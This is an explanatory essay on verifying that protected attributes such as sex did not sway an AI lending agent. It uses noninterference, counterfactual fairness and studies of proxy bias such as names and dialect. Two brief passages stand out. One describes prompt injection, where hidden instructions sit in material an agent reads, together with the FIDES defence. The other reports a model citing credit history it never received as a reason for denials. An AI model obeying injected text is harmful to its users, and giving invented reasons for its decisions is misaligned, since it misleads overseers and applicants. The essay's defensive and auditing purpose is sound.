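# Verifying that sensitive attributes did not influence an AI agent's decision

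## What it means for an attribute to influence an agent's decision

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model, lets it use tools such as databases, and acts on its output. Lenders, employers and hospitals can use agents to make decisions about people. Many countries' laws bar certain traits, called protected attributes, from playing a part in such decisions. In US credit law, these include race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. Verification here means giving an outsider who has no reason to trust the organization using the agent good grounds to believe that a protected attribute did not influence a decision.

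*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that about 38% of lenders had adopted AI by 2024, and that 63% of those adopters relied on outside vendors' systems for work such as underwriting and risk scoring. A conventional credit-scoring formula has a fixed list of inputs that an auditor can check. But an agent reads free text and looks up further material as it works, so a protected attribute can enter its inputs in many more ways.

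### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text. Its context is everything it receives for one output. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design of an AI agent, called the agent loop. A program keeps a list of messages containing the developer's instructions, the task, the model's earlier outputs and any tool results. On each pass, the program joins the list into one string and feeds it to the model. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The model cannot run the tool itself, so the program runs it, adds the result to the list and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer.

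An agent's memory is also text. The program stores notes from earlier conversations and pastes them into the context when they seem relevant. Each new piece of output can then draw on those notes, along with everything else earlier in the context.

The same input can also yield different outputs. The model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

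p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

The sum runs over all tokens, and *T* is the temperature setting. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a toy customer-service agent that scores four possible next steps: looking up the order (2.5), escalating the case (1.35), asking a question (1.0) and denying the request (−1.0). At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. At a temperature of 2, the probability of a denial rises to 7.9%. Software draws a pseudo-random number to pick the token, which then joins the context and affects every later token. A different early draw can therefore lead to a different tool call, different evidence and a different decision.

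Setting the temperature to zero makes the software choose the top-scoring token every time, which removes random sampling but not all variation. Servers process several customers' requests together, and the grouping can slightly change how the arithmetic rounds, which is enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) finds divergence even among requests that the server handles one at a time, because reusing stored work from an earlier request also changes the computation. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured negligible variation for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant variation for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Borderline applicants are therefore the most likely to get a different answer on a second try, and a small influence from a protected attribute would also matter most for them.

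### A lending agent

A hypothetical applicant, Laura Bennett, requests $18,000 from a lender whose AI agent handles personal loans. Her form lists her title ("Ms."), first name, income and employer. US lenders generally may not ask an applicant's sex, but a federal credit rule, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, lets a form include an optional title field. Bennett attaches a letter explaining that her income dropped last year because she took five months of maternity leave. The agent's memory also contains a summary of an earlier conversation, which includes the words "she asked about deferring two card payments".

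The program starts a run by building a context from its instructions, the form, the letter and the summary. The model first outputs a tool call for Bennett's credit-bureau record. The program fetches the record, which lists her open accounts, balances and late payments, and adds it to the context. The model then outputs "approve" or "refuse", and the program carries out that decision.

Sex could affect what the model does before it reaches a decision. The model might ask Bennett for another payslip when it would have gone straight to a decision for a man. For this reason, *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for discrimination by agents, counts such requests separately from approvals.

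The letter is difficult because one sentence in it reveals both a drop in Bennett's income and Bennett's sex. A lender has a legitimate interest in the drop, but the Code of Federal Regulations (2017) forbids lenders to assume that any category of people will have children and so earn less in future. Refusing Bennett because her income fell is legally different from refusing her because the model associates mothers with unreliable earnings, but the model outputs the same word in both cases.

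### Four claims that sound alike

A lender who says that sex played no part in the decision could mean any of these:

- Sex was absent from the input.
- Sex was present in the input but unused.
- Proxies for sex were unused, a proxy being an input that is not the protected attribute but carries information about it, such as a first name.
- Outcomes are equal for women and men.

Absence is the easiest to check but establishes the least. The lender can delete the title field and still leave "Laura" and the maternity leave in the context. Agarwal and colleagues measured the effect of a proxy alone, using 8,373 matched pairs built from real mortgage applications that lenders had denied. The two versions of each application differed only in the neighborhood's minority share of the population and, slightly, in its relative income. Neither version included the applicant's race. Three of four small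 open models denied the minority-neighborhood version significantly more often. The widest gap was in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the versions with Hispanic neighborhoods and 34.0% of their matched counterparts.

Telling the models to disregard the neighborhood did not reliably reduce the gap. It cut Llama's average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 4.1 to 4.6. These figures are a poor guide to what a large current model would do at a real lender. The prompts gave no credit scores, which may have made the models rely more on the neighborhood, and a stated minority percentage is about as direct as a proxy can be. The figures still show that leaving an attribute out does not guarantee that it has no influence on the decision.

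The US rules are closer to "present but unused". Under CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a lender may generally consider any information it has obtained, so long as it does not use the information to discriminate on a prohibited basis. The word "Ms." can therefore lawfully appear in the model's context. Reading the input can't show whether the model complied, because that depends on what the model did with the information.

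Before anyone can test the claim about proxies, someone must decide which inputs are allowed despite their correlation with the sensitive attribute, because otherwise the claim rules out almost every input a lender uses. Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, imagine a bank that asks a regulator to certify its loan system. Salary is correlated with gender, but a bank that had to ignore salary might stop lending altogether. So they let the regulator approve some inputs as "allowed variables" if the bank shows business necessity, and apply the test for proxies to the rest.

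Several inputs can also combine to act as a proxy. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, pet ownership is equally common among women and men, but it is strongly correlated with salary for men and not at all for women. Pet ownership alone therefore carries no information about gender, but pet ownership and salary together carry more than salary alone. An auditor who checked the inputs one by one would miss this additional information.

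Whether an attribute influences decisions is separate from whether outcomes are equal across groups. Suppose the agent looks only at income and approves everyone who earns over $40,000. If 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women earn that much, the approval rates differ by 15 percentage points, even though sex was never in the input. The lender could equalize the rates by setting a lower income threshold for women, but its decisions would then depend on sex.

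Direct discrimination, called disparate treatment in US law, means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, means applying a rule that looks neutral but disadvantages one group more than others, without a legitimate justification. Proof that an agent had access to someone's sex but did not use it rebuts a charge of direct discrimination, as long as nobody deliberately substituted a proxy for sex. Equal outcomes across groups rebut a charge of indirect discrimination, and a good justification for unequal outcomes can too.

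Whether using a proxy counts as disparate treatment depends on intent. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lending platform, describes disparate treatment as decisions intentionally based on a protected characteristic. A lender that chooses first names as a stand-in for sex fits that description. It is much less clear whether a lender does if its model learned the association on its own.

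Whether US credit law covers indirect discrimination is in dispute. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed indirect discrimination from the credit rules effective July 21, and two organizations sued in October to undo the change (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

### Where evidence can come from

Some evidence comes from how the developers built the system. Costa and colleagues, at Microsoft, designed an agent called FIDES to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. FIDES labels data and applies the same labels to anything the agent derives from it. A separate component then blocks consequential actions, such as sending mail to an outside address, when the labels show that untrusted text is in the context. This check does not depend on the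 model ignoring the hidden instructions, and with suitable policies FIDES stopped every injection attack in a standard set of tests. A lender could use the same method to label applicants' sex instead of untrusted text. The resulting guarantee would cover even applicants unlike those tested, but only for the data that had been labeled.

Testers can study an agent's behavior without examining its internals. Morla and colleagues invent applicants and submit each application under six names that signal three racial groups and two sexes, keeping everything else the same. They also resubmit identical applications to measure how much the decisions vary when nothing changes. This method can detect the influence of a proxy that the developers overlooked. However, it covers only the cases the testers try, and names signal social class as well as race, so a difference in decisions between two names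 has no single clear cause.

The remaining option is to inspect a decision already made, using the log of the run, the reasons the model gave or the model's internal activity. A refused applicant will usually care most about this option, since it concerns her own case. The model's stated reasons may be unreliable. One of the models that Agarwal and colleagues tested, adapted for finance, cited credit history in 52.6% of denials for Black neighborhoods in Georgia and 45.9% of denials for the matched White neighborhoods, even though its prompts contained no credit history.

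### Why one log is not enough

Suppose the agent refuses Bennett's application, and the lender has kept a full record of the run: the context, every output, the tool call and the bureau's reply. The lender can tell from the record whether her sex was in the input, but not whether it affected the decision, because that depends on what the agent would have done if the applicant's sex had been different, and that run never took place.

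Rerunning the agent once with "Mr." in the title field tells the lender very little. If the chance of refusal is 40% whatever the title, two runs, one with each title, will disagree 48% of the time through sampling alone. If the title matters a great deal, with a 60% chance of refusal for "Ms." and 40% for "Mr.", the two runs will disagree 52% of the time, so one pair of decisions is not enough to tell these agents apart.

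Fixing the random draws helps somewhat. Hydari and Iqbal explain that a run repeats exactly if the model, context, settings, state of the random-number generator and numerical environment are all the same. A lender that runs its own servers could replay Bennett's refusal, then replay it with the title changed to "Mr." and the same draws, using the stored bureau record in case the live one has changed. Lenders that rent a model from a provider usually lack that much control. One replay can still miss a real influence. If the probability of approval is 60% with one title and 65% with the other, and a single draw decides the outcome, the same draw gives both versions of the application the same answer 95 times in 100.

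The tester also has to decide which details to change. If only the title changes, the application comes from a Mr. Laura Bennett who took maternity leave, and the model may react to that inconsistency rather than to the applicant's sex. Also changing the name, the letter and the "she" in the stored summary makes the application more believable, but it tests a broader claim than one about the title alone.

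## Stating the claim as a property that can be checked

Before anyone can prove or test the claim that sex played no part in the decision on Laura Bennett's application, the lender must write down which inputs change, which stay the same, and which outputs have to match. Security researchers have had a definition of this kind since 1982, and fairness researchers later borrowed it.

### Noninterference

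*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines what it means for a shared computer to keep one group's activity hidden from another. If officers and clerks share a machine, for example, the officers do not interfere with the clerks when nothing the officers do affects what the clerks can see. The test is to delete every officer's command from a sequence of commands and run the machine again from the same starting point. For any sequence, every clerk must get the same output as before.

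A program that makes one decision from one set of inputs needs only a simpler version. Let *g* be the protected attribute, *u* all the other inputs and *P* the program. *P* satisfies noninterference if

P(g1, u) = P(g2, u) for all g1, g2 and u.

For the lending agent, *g* could be the title field and *u* could be everything else: the first name, the income, the letter and the stored summary. The agent chooses its own queries, so *u* must also include the answer the credit bureau would give to any query. The agent may read the title, as US rules allow, as long as changing the title would not change any decision.

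The equation does not limit how the agent uses *u*, so the claim covers only the inputs listed in *g*. For example, if *g* is the title alone, an agent that refuses everyone named Laura still satisfies noninterference.

The lender also has to choose what counts as output. If *P* returns only "approve" or "refuse", the agent can ask women for more payslips than men and still pass. Counting tool calls and messages as output gives a stronger claim.

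An agent that samples its tokens can give two answers to the same input, so the equation can fail even when nothing has changed. The usual remedy is to compare probabilities:

Pr[P(g1, u) = d] = Pr[P(g2, u) = d] for all g1, g2, u and every decision d.

If the agent approves Bennett's application 60% of the time with "Ms.", it must approve it 60% of the time with "Mr.". A language model is unlikely to meet this exactly, because changing one token usually shifts all the later scores a little. *PACE* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) states a version for tool-using agents with a tolerance, δ. It compares the probabilities of everything the agent might send out in two contexts that differ only in a secret, and requires the difference to be at most δ for every such pair. For a yes-or-no decision, the difference is the gap between the two approval probabilities, so a δ of 0.01 allows a gap of up to one percentage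 point for any applicant. Li and colleagues use this property as a standard but do not claim that their own defense for agents meets it.

A stricter option is to count the random draws as part of *u*. Teuber and Beckert (2023), in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that this turns a random program into a deterministic one. With the same *u*, including the draws, the decision must then stay the same when the sensitive attribute changes. Suppose an agent draws a number between 0 and 1, approves women when it is below 0.5 and approves men when it is above. Both sexes have a 50% chance of approval, so the probabilities match, yet every draw gives a woman and a man opposite answers. Chockler and Halpern prefer to require equal outcomes, because they want a system to be fair to each applicant. A lender that rents its model usually can't control the draws, so in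 practice it can only make the claim about probabilities.

### Why the claim concerns pairs of runs

Many software requirements apply to one run at a time. For example, a single log can show that a program broke the rule "never write to the network after reading a file". Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call these requirements trace properties, where a trace is the record of one run. Under noninterference, whether one run is acceptable depends on which other runs the system can produce. Clarkson and Schneider call this kind of requirement, which applies to the whole set of runs, a hyperproperty. A limit on average response time is also a hyperproperty, since a slow reply is acceptable if enough of the others are fast.

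This is the formal reason why the log of Bennett's refusal can't settle the matter. Two runs of a deterministic program are enough to disprove noninterference if they have the same *u* but different values of *g* and produce different decisions. Two such runs of a sampled agent don't disprove it, because the property compares probabilities and, as Li and colleagues note, no finite sample is conclusive evidence of a violation. More runs can only make a violation more or less likely.

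Clarkson and Schneider also describe how restricting what a system does can break a guarantee that held before. Suppose a system may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies a rule about which outputs are *possible*. A restricted version that always outputs the secret leaks it completely, even though the original system could have produced every one of the same runs.

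Lowering an agent's temperature is a restriction of this sort, so a guarantee established at one temperature may not hold at another. Suppose that with "Mr." the agent decides at once and approves with probability 0.6. With "Ms." it first picks one of three follow-up steps. One has probability 0.4 and leads to refusal, while the other two have probability 0.3 each and lead to approval, so the chance of approval is again 0.6. At temperature zero the agent always takes the most likely option, so it approves "Mr." and refuses "Ms.".

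### Treating protected attributes as secrets

In *Algorithmic Fairness and Secure Information Flow*, Beckert, Kirsten and Schefczyk proposed treating a protected attribute as a secret input and the decision as a public output. If the attribute can't leak into the output, it can't have influenced the decision. Auditors can therefore use tools that security researchers built to find leaks. These tools analyze a program's code, so they need no data about applicants. But Beckert and colleagues warn that the tools can't handle most programs produced by machine learning, and that they can catch a proxy only if someone specifies its correlation with the protected attribute, because that correlation doesn't appear in the code.

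Teuber and Beckert connect noninterference to demographic parity, which means equal approval rates across groups. Noninterference implies demographic parity if the attribute is statistically independent of the other inputs. Let P(g, u) equal 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. Then

Pr[approve | g1] = Σ Pr[u | g1] × P(g1, u)
= Σ Pr[u] × P(g1, u), because u is independent of g
= Σ Pr[u] × P(g2, u), by noninterference
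= Pr[approve | g2].

Each sum runs over all values of *u*. The independence assumption is strong and rarely holds for real applicants. For example, the agent that approves everyone earning over $40,000 satisfies noninterference but not demographic parity.

Equal approval rates don't show that gender had no influence, even when gender is independent of the other inputs. Teuber and Beckert's *Formally Verified Algorithmic Fairness using Information-Flow Tools* gives the example of a program that decides on loans of 1 to 10 units, all equally likely. It approves one gender for loans of 5 or less and the other for loans above 5. Both genders have an approval rate of 50%, so an audit of approval rates would find no difference between them, yet changing the applicant's gender reverses the decision for every loan size.

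Their other example is a deliberately obscure hiring program that reads gender and race. It subtracts 360 from some applicants' scores, multiplies, divides, and later adds various amounts back. When college rank and years of experience each run from 1 to 5, all the adjustments cancel, and every applicant's score comes to experience × (experience + college rank). The program therefore satisfies noninterference. Few people would see that from the code, but KeY, a tool for proving facts about programs, can prove it. The proof holds for every hiring threshold, so the employer could let a machine-learning system choose the threshold.

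Teuber and Beckert also tested the approach on real software. German employers must deduct wage tax from salaries, and the government publishes a Java program of about 1,500 lines for computing it. The program needs each employee's religion because it also computes church tax, so a programming error could let religion affect the wage tax. The program has 35 inputs, 21 of which can be any integer, so nobody could test every combination. Teuber and Beckert ran the automatic analysis tool Joana on the versions for 2015 to 2023 and proved that religion does not influence the wage tax in any of them. This is the "present but unused" claim that a lender would like to make. But Joana works on ordinary code, and Teuber and Beckert knew of no equivalent tool for machine-learned systems.

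Such proofs can be hard to find even for ordinary code. Chockler and Halpern show that deciding whether a system is fair to every possible applicant is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. Checking one applicant is much easier. For a deterministic system, the regulator runs the application once for each value of the protected attribute and compares the decisions. Chockler and Halpern therefore suggest checking a large sample of actual applicants, since a bank whose application has 1,000 yes-or-no inputs will see only a tiny fraction of the 2^1000 possible applications.

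### Measuring how far a program falls short

Noninterference either holds or fails, so an auditor can't use it to judge which of two flawed programs is worse. For yes-or-no decisions, Teuber and Beckert propose a measure called fairness spread, *S*. To compute it, an auditor finds the largest difference in approval probability between any two groups for each value of *u*, then averages these differences, weighting each by how common that value of *u* is.

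They apply it to three short credit programs. Each receives an age group from 0 to 9 and a credit score from 1 to 10, with all scores equally likely. The group-only program approves everyone outside group 0. The score-only program approves scores of 8 or more. The mixed program requires a score of at least 8 from groups 6 and up, and at least 6 from everyone else.

The spread can also come from a security measure. Suppose an observer sees an applicant's score and decision and gets one guess at the age group. Let *V* be the probability that the guess is right when all groups are equally common. With |G| groups,

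S = |G| × V − 1.

Under the group-only program, a refusal reveals that the group is 0, while an approval leaves nine possible groups. So V = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2, and S = 10 × 0.2 − 1 = 1. For a deterministic program, a quicker way to calculate V is to count the combinations of score and decision that can occur and divide by the number of scores times the number of groups.

| Program | Possible score-decision pairs | V | S |
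|---|---|---|---|
| Group-only | 20 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| Score-only | 10 | 0.10 | 0.0 |
| Mixed | 12 | 0.12 | 0.2 |

The mixed program's spread of 0.2 comes from applicants with scores of 6 and 7, for whom age group determines the decision. If 30% of applicants had those scores instead of 20%, the spread would rise to 0.3.

Teuber and Beckert compute *V* as if the groups were equally common because the real proportions can hide discrimination. If 98% of applicants belong to one group, the observer does best by always guessing that group, and *V* can stay at 0.98 even if the program refuses everyone else. The spread does not depend on group sizes, but it is still an average. For an applicant with a score of 6, the mixed program's gap between age groups is as large as possible, so the program would fail Li and colleagues' worst-case test for any tolerance below 1.

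### When the attribute affects the other inputs

Bennett's income fell because she took maternity leave, and it might not have fallen if she had been a man. A noninterference test changes her sex but keeps the lower income. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) also adjusts everything that sex affects.

They start from a causal model, a set of equations that compute a person's characteristics from one another and from background factors that the model does not explain. For Bennett, the calculation has three steps:

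1. Use her actual data to estimate her background factors, such as her skills.
2. Set her sex to male.
3. Recompute her leave, income and other inputs from the same background factors, and run the program on the result.

The program is counterfactually fair if the probability of each decision is the same with and without the change. In symbols, let *x* be her actual inputs and D(g) the decision after setting the attribute to *g*. Then for every decision *d*,

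Pr[D(g1) = d | x, g1] = Pr[D(g2) = d | x, g1].

Both sides are conditional on her actual sex, g1, because the estimate of her background factors always comes from her actual data.

An agent that refuses Bennett a loan only because of her lower income can satisfy noninterference, but it is not counterfactually fair if a man with the same background factors would have kept his income and got the loan. The two definitions match only when the attribute has no effect on the other inputs, although Beckert and colleagues equate the basic form of noninterference with counterfactual fairness.

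Teuber and Beckert reduce counterfactual fairness to noninterference by writing the causal model as code and joining it to the decision program. The combined program takes the protected attribute and the background factors, computes the remaining inputs, and passes them to the original program. A deterministic yes-or-no program is counterfactually fair exactly when this combined program satisfies noninterference, which tools that search for leaks can check. For an agent that samples its decisions, the verifier must still choose between requiring equal probabilities and requiring equal decisions for the same random draws. Kusner and colleagues chose equal probabilities, partly because they thought it was unclear whether separate random draws would be unfair.

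Adding a causal model can reverse which program looks fairer. In Teuber and Beckert's invented example, a credit score is the sum of an income value from 0 to 9 and a neighborhood value. The neighborhood value runs from −1 to 5 for age groups 6 and up and from −3 to 3 for everyone else, with all values in a range equally likely, so older applicants score two points higher on average. Under this model, the score-only program has a spread of 0.27 and the mixed program has a spread of 0.23. The mixed program, which uses age, now looks fairer because it requires two more points from older applicants, which offsets their advantage. It approves 40% of both groups, while the score-only program approves 40% of older applicants and 21% of younger ones.

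A car-insurance example, which Teuber and Beckert adapted from Kusner and colleagues, makes the conflict sharper. An insurer wants to charge aggressive drivers more but can observe only gender and engine power. In the causal model,

engine power = 3 × gender + 8 × aggressiveness,

where gender is 0 or 1, and accidents depend on aggressiveness alone. A program that looks only at engine power has a fairness spread of 0.36, because drivers of one gender have more powerful engines whether or not they are aggressive. A program that uses both inputs can correct for this. It computes roughly 2.5 × engine power − 7.5 × gender, which comes to 20 × aggressiveness for everyone, and Teuber and Beckert find it counterfactually fair.

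The gender-blind program satisfies noninterference but is not counterfactually fair. The program that uses gender is counterfactually fair but violates noninterference, since two drivers with the same engine can pay different premiums because of their gender. The two properties conflict here, so a lender that promised both without checking its causal assumptions could easily be promising something impossible. The US rule against using sex to discriminate is closer to noninterference, and a lender that subtracted points for one sex would have trouble defending itself with a causal model.

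Both properties hold if the program uses only inputs that the attribute does not affect. Kusner and colleagues warn that there may be few or no such inputs. They also measured how counterfactual fairness affects accuracy, using data on 21,790 US law students to predict first-year grades. The typical error was 0.873 with all the data and 0.894 without race and sex. Two counterfactually fair methods had errors of 0.918 and 0.929. Leaving out race and sex did not achieve counterfactual fairness, because changing a student's race still shifted the predictions under the model they assumed.

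### The part of a causal model that no data can test

Kusner and colleagues concede that the equations in a causal model are "in general unfalsifiable", even with experimental data on every variable. In the neighborhood example, Teuber and Beckert's model gives a person a separate, unrelated neighborhood value for each age band. Suppose instead that moving someone from the younger band to the older one raises their neighborhood value by exactly two points. Each age group has the same spread of neighborhoods as before, and an experiment that somehow assigned people's ages would produce the same data. But the mixed program's fairness spread drops from 0.23 to zero, because an older applicant's score and the bar now rise together. The score-only program's falls to 0.19. The same data therefore fit both a model in which the mixed program would treat 23% of people differently if their age band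 changed and one in which it would treat nobody differently.

This problem underlies a dispute over whether the causal model is needed. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) argues that any algorithm with equal approval rates needs only a trivial change to become counterfactually fair. Silva, who helped introduce counterfactual fairness, replied with a counterexample in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). In a lending version of it, the lender would score each applicant's income only against others of the same sex. If incomes follow a bell curve, approval rates come out equal. But whether a particular woman would have had the same standing among men depends on how her income relates to the income she would have had as a man, and nobody can observe both. Silva's argument is stronger, because equal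 rates guarantee counterfactual fairness only under an assumption about how those two incomes relate.

*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning (2021)* places the problem earlier, when someone has to choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and which of them count as close to the real one before applying the definition. The lender has to decide whether a male Bennett would have had a child, taken leave, or worked in the same occupation, and its answers determine what income figure the program receives.

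A proof of counterfactual fairness is therefore only as reliable as its causal model, so an auditor has to examine that model along with the code. Teuber and Beckert worry that engineers will use a proof as a "seal" on their software without understanding its assumptions. They recommend publishing every assumption and limitation with the result.

### Writing in permitted uses

Both definitions are often too strict. Chockler and Halpern's "allowed variables", such as salary, are one way to relax them. The regulator changes the applicant's sex, holds the allowed variables at their actual values, and lets the other variables change as a result.

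Kusner and colleagues describe a similar approach, path-specific counterfactual fairness, which forbids only some of the routes by which an attribute can affect a decision. They illustrate it with a simplified version of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. Women applied more often to the most competitive courses, so more of them were rejected. If the university regards the choice of course as the applicant's own, the test holds that choice fixed and checks whether gender affects admission in any other way.

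Teuber and Beckert apply this to their credit programs. If the lender may consider where someone lives, perhaps because a house serves as collateral, the test holds the neighborhood fixed. The score-only program's spread returns to zero, and the mixed program's is 0.19. The ranking has now changed again, although neither program has changed:

| What happens to the other inputs when age group changes | Score-only program | Mixed program |
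|---|---|---|
| Credit score stays fixed | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Neighborhood value takes a separate value | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Neighborhood value shifts by exactly two points | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Neighborhood stays fixed as a permitted use | 0.00 | 0.19 |

Chockler and Halpern show that permitting more inputs can make a system harder to certify. In their example, men have high salaries and high impulsivity, women have low salaries and low impulsivity, and the bank approves anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity. Everyone gets a loan, so the system is fair. If the regulator then allows salary as an input, the test changes a woman's gender but keeps her salary low. Her impulsivity becomes high, as it is for men, so the bank refuses her and the system fails. A regulator therefore has to repeat the whole check whenever the list of allowed variables changes.

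Another approach is to permit a limited fact about the attribute itself. Beckert and colleagues consider a lender that may use age only to check whether an applicant will repay the loan before retiring:

age + duration ≤ retirement age.

Teuber and Beckert extended this idea to what they call restricted information flow. The developer writes a rule, *R*, that sorts each combination of attribute g and other inputs u into a category. The program must make the same decision for g1 and g2 whenever R(g1, u) = R(g2, u). They originally claimed that this guarantees equal approval rates within each category if the attribute is independent of the other inputs. They made a parallel claim for conditional information flow, which lifts the noninterference requirement whenever a stated condition holds.

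Both claims are wrong, and Teuber and Beckert withdrew them in a corrigendum after Marco Favier sent them a counterexample. The conference version of the paper still contains the restricted-flow claim, so a lender could cite it in good faith. Favier's example has two groups, A and B, and one other input, *u*, which is true or false. All four combinations are equally likely. The program returns *u* in category 0 and the opposite of *u* in category 1:

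| Group | u | Category | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | 0 | approve |
| A | false | 1 | approve |
| B | true | 1 | refuse |
| B | false | 0 | refuse |

The program approves everyone in group A and refuses everyone in group B, yet it satisfies restricted information flow. For any given *u*, the two groups fall into different categories, so the definition never compares them. The corrigendum does not affect the results on plain noninterference, fairness spread and causal models.

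Chockler and Halpern's separate test for proxies would catch this program if the category were an allowed variable. The group can be determined from the category and *u* together, though not from the category alone, so *u* acts as a forbidden proxy. The retirement rule poses a milder version of the same risk. Anyone who knows the loan's duration and the retirement age can work out from the answer whether the applicant is above or below a certain age. An auditor who accepts an exception like this should check what can be inferred from it in combination with every other input the agent receives.

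## Finding every input that carries the attribute

A proof of noninterference covers only the inputs listed as protected, so the lender has to search everything the agent reads about Laura Bennett for every piece of text that reveals her sex, directly or through a proxy.

### What the lending agent reads

The form is the simplest input to check. The title "Ms." directly indicates Bennett's sex. Other fields give weaker hints, since an email address often contains a first name and most workers in some occupations are women.

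A first name is a strong clue only to a reader who knows the naming customs behind it. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) tested how well language models can infer sex from 200 Chinese names. With a plain prompt, as few as 8% of the names got an answer, and 94% of those answers were correct. Asking which sex more commonly has each name raised the share answered to 100%, but accuracy fell to 55%. A wrong guess can still affect a decision, because an agent that mistakes a man for a woman may treat him as it treats women. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that six frontier models also misjudged how old writers were when their style did not fit the stereotype for their age.

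The mention of maternity leave in Bennett's letter is easy to spot, but ordinary details can together reveal the same information. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) created 100 résumés without names and added lines about languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. They then had Gemini 3 Flash guess each candidate's sex. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.47 with none of these lines, 0.77 with languages and activities, 0.86 with volunteering added, and 0.98 with hobbies as well. The details also affected how 18 models scored the résumés, with the male versions ranking above the female ones in all four ethnic groups tested. Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotyped details, such as building PCs for men and baking pastries for women, so a typical loan letter would probably reveal less.

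Writing can reveal its author even without such details. *Beyond Memorization* (2023) found that language models could infer traits such as location, income and sex from real Reddit profiles with up to 85% accuracy. Current models can sometimes identify the writer. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 single texts with no web access and no list of candidates. It correctly named the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews of scientific papers. It also found the username behind 69% of comments by people who had posted on Reddit more than 500 times in the past year. A model that can identify a writer may also be able to determine their sex, whatever the lender deletes from the letter. But success depends on how much of the person's writing was in the training data, so few loan applicants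 are likely to be this easy to identify.

Tool results can reintroduce information the lender has removed. If the lender deletes "Laura" from the form, the credit bureau's reply may still include her full name, a former surname or an account she shares with a husband. The lender has to redact each reply before it enters the agent's context.

The agent's memory has the same problem, and replacing "she" with "the applicant" may not solve it. The model that wrote the summary had access to Bennett's name, which may have affected its choice of words. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) gave models 30 real job-seeker profiles, each paired with 40 different names, and had them write German résumés. The researchers then deleted the names and neutralized gendered job titles. A simple predictor based on word counts still correctly identified the original name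 as male or female in 82.5% of GPT-4o-mini's résumés and 87.7% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

The main clue was the gender-neutral word *Fachkraft* ("specialist"), which the models tended to use for women, while using other words with much the same meaning for men. The same test barely detected whether the name was German or Turkish, with accuracy between 50% and 52%. English has fewer gendered job titles, and both models are small and dated, so the figures may not apply to Bennett's summary. Either way, the lender has an easy remedy, which is to remove the name before the model writes the summary.

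Documents that the agent fetches are the hardest to list in advance, because the agent chooses them during the run. A staff page might describe Bennett as "she", and a page about her education might name a women's college. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added an alumni group to résumés without names. Models favored candidates from two historically Black institutions, Howard and Morehouse, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory. The gap shrank when Karvonen and Marks suppressed the models' internal representation of race, which suggests that race was at least part of the cause, though college prestige could also have contributed.

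### Dialect

A lender cannot remove some proxies by deleting words. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models texts in African American English and in standard American English, including 2,019 tweets paired with translations, without ever mentioning the writer's race. They then asked the models to judge the writer, for instance by completing the phrase "a person who says this tends to be".

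The models assigned less prestigious jobs to writers of African American English. In imaginary trials where a text by the defendant was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. Among defendants already guilty of murder, they sentenced 27.7% of African American English users and 22.8% of standard English users to death. No court would decide a case this way, and the newest model tested was GPT-4, but the experiment showed that dialect alone could change a model's judgment.

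Newer models do the same. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5, on 15 short self-introductions written in both dialects. The models answered yes or no to whether the writer was hireable. The share of yes answers was lower for African American English in all 19 models, by an average of 30.5 percentage points. When only a name differed, all 19 favored Black names over White ones, by an average of 3.1 points.

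An auditor who tested only names would therefore conclude that these models slightly favor Black applicants. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the most noticeable bias. The texts were few and packed with dialect features, so the penalty for a real letter could be much smaller. The problem extends beyond the United States. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models* (2026) found that ten models also associated Nigerian Pidgin with more negative descriptions relevant to housing.

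### Measuring what redaction leaves behind

A lender can estimate how much information about sex survives redaction:

1. Redact the applications exactly as the live system would.
2. Train a predictor to guess sex from the remaining text, using applicants whose sex is known.
3. Test it on people who were not in the training data, and compare its accuracy with the base rate, which is the score from always guessing the more common sex.
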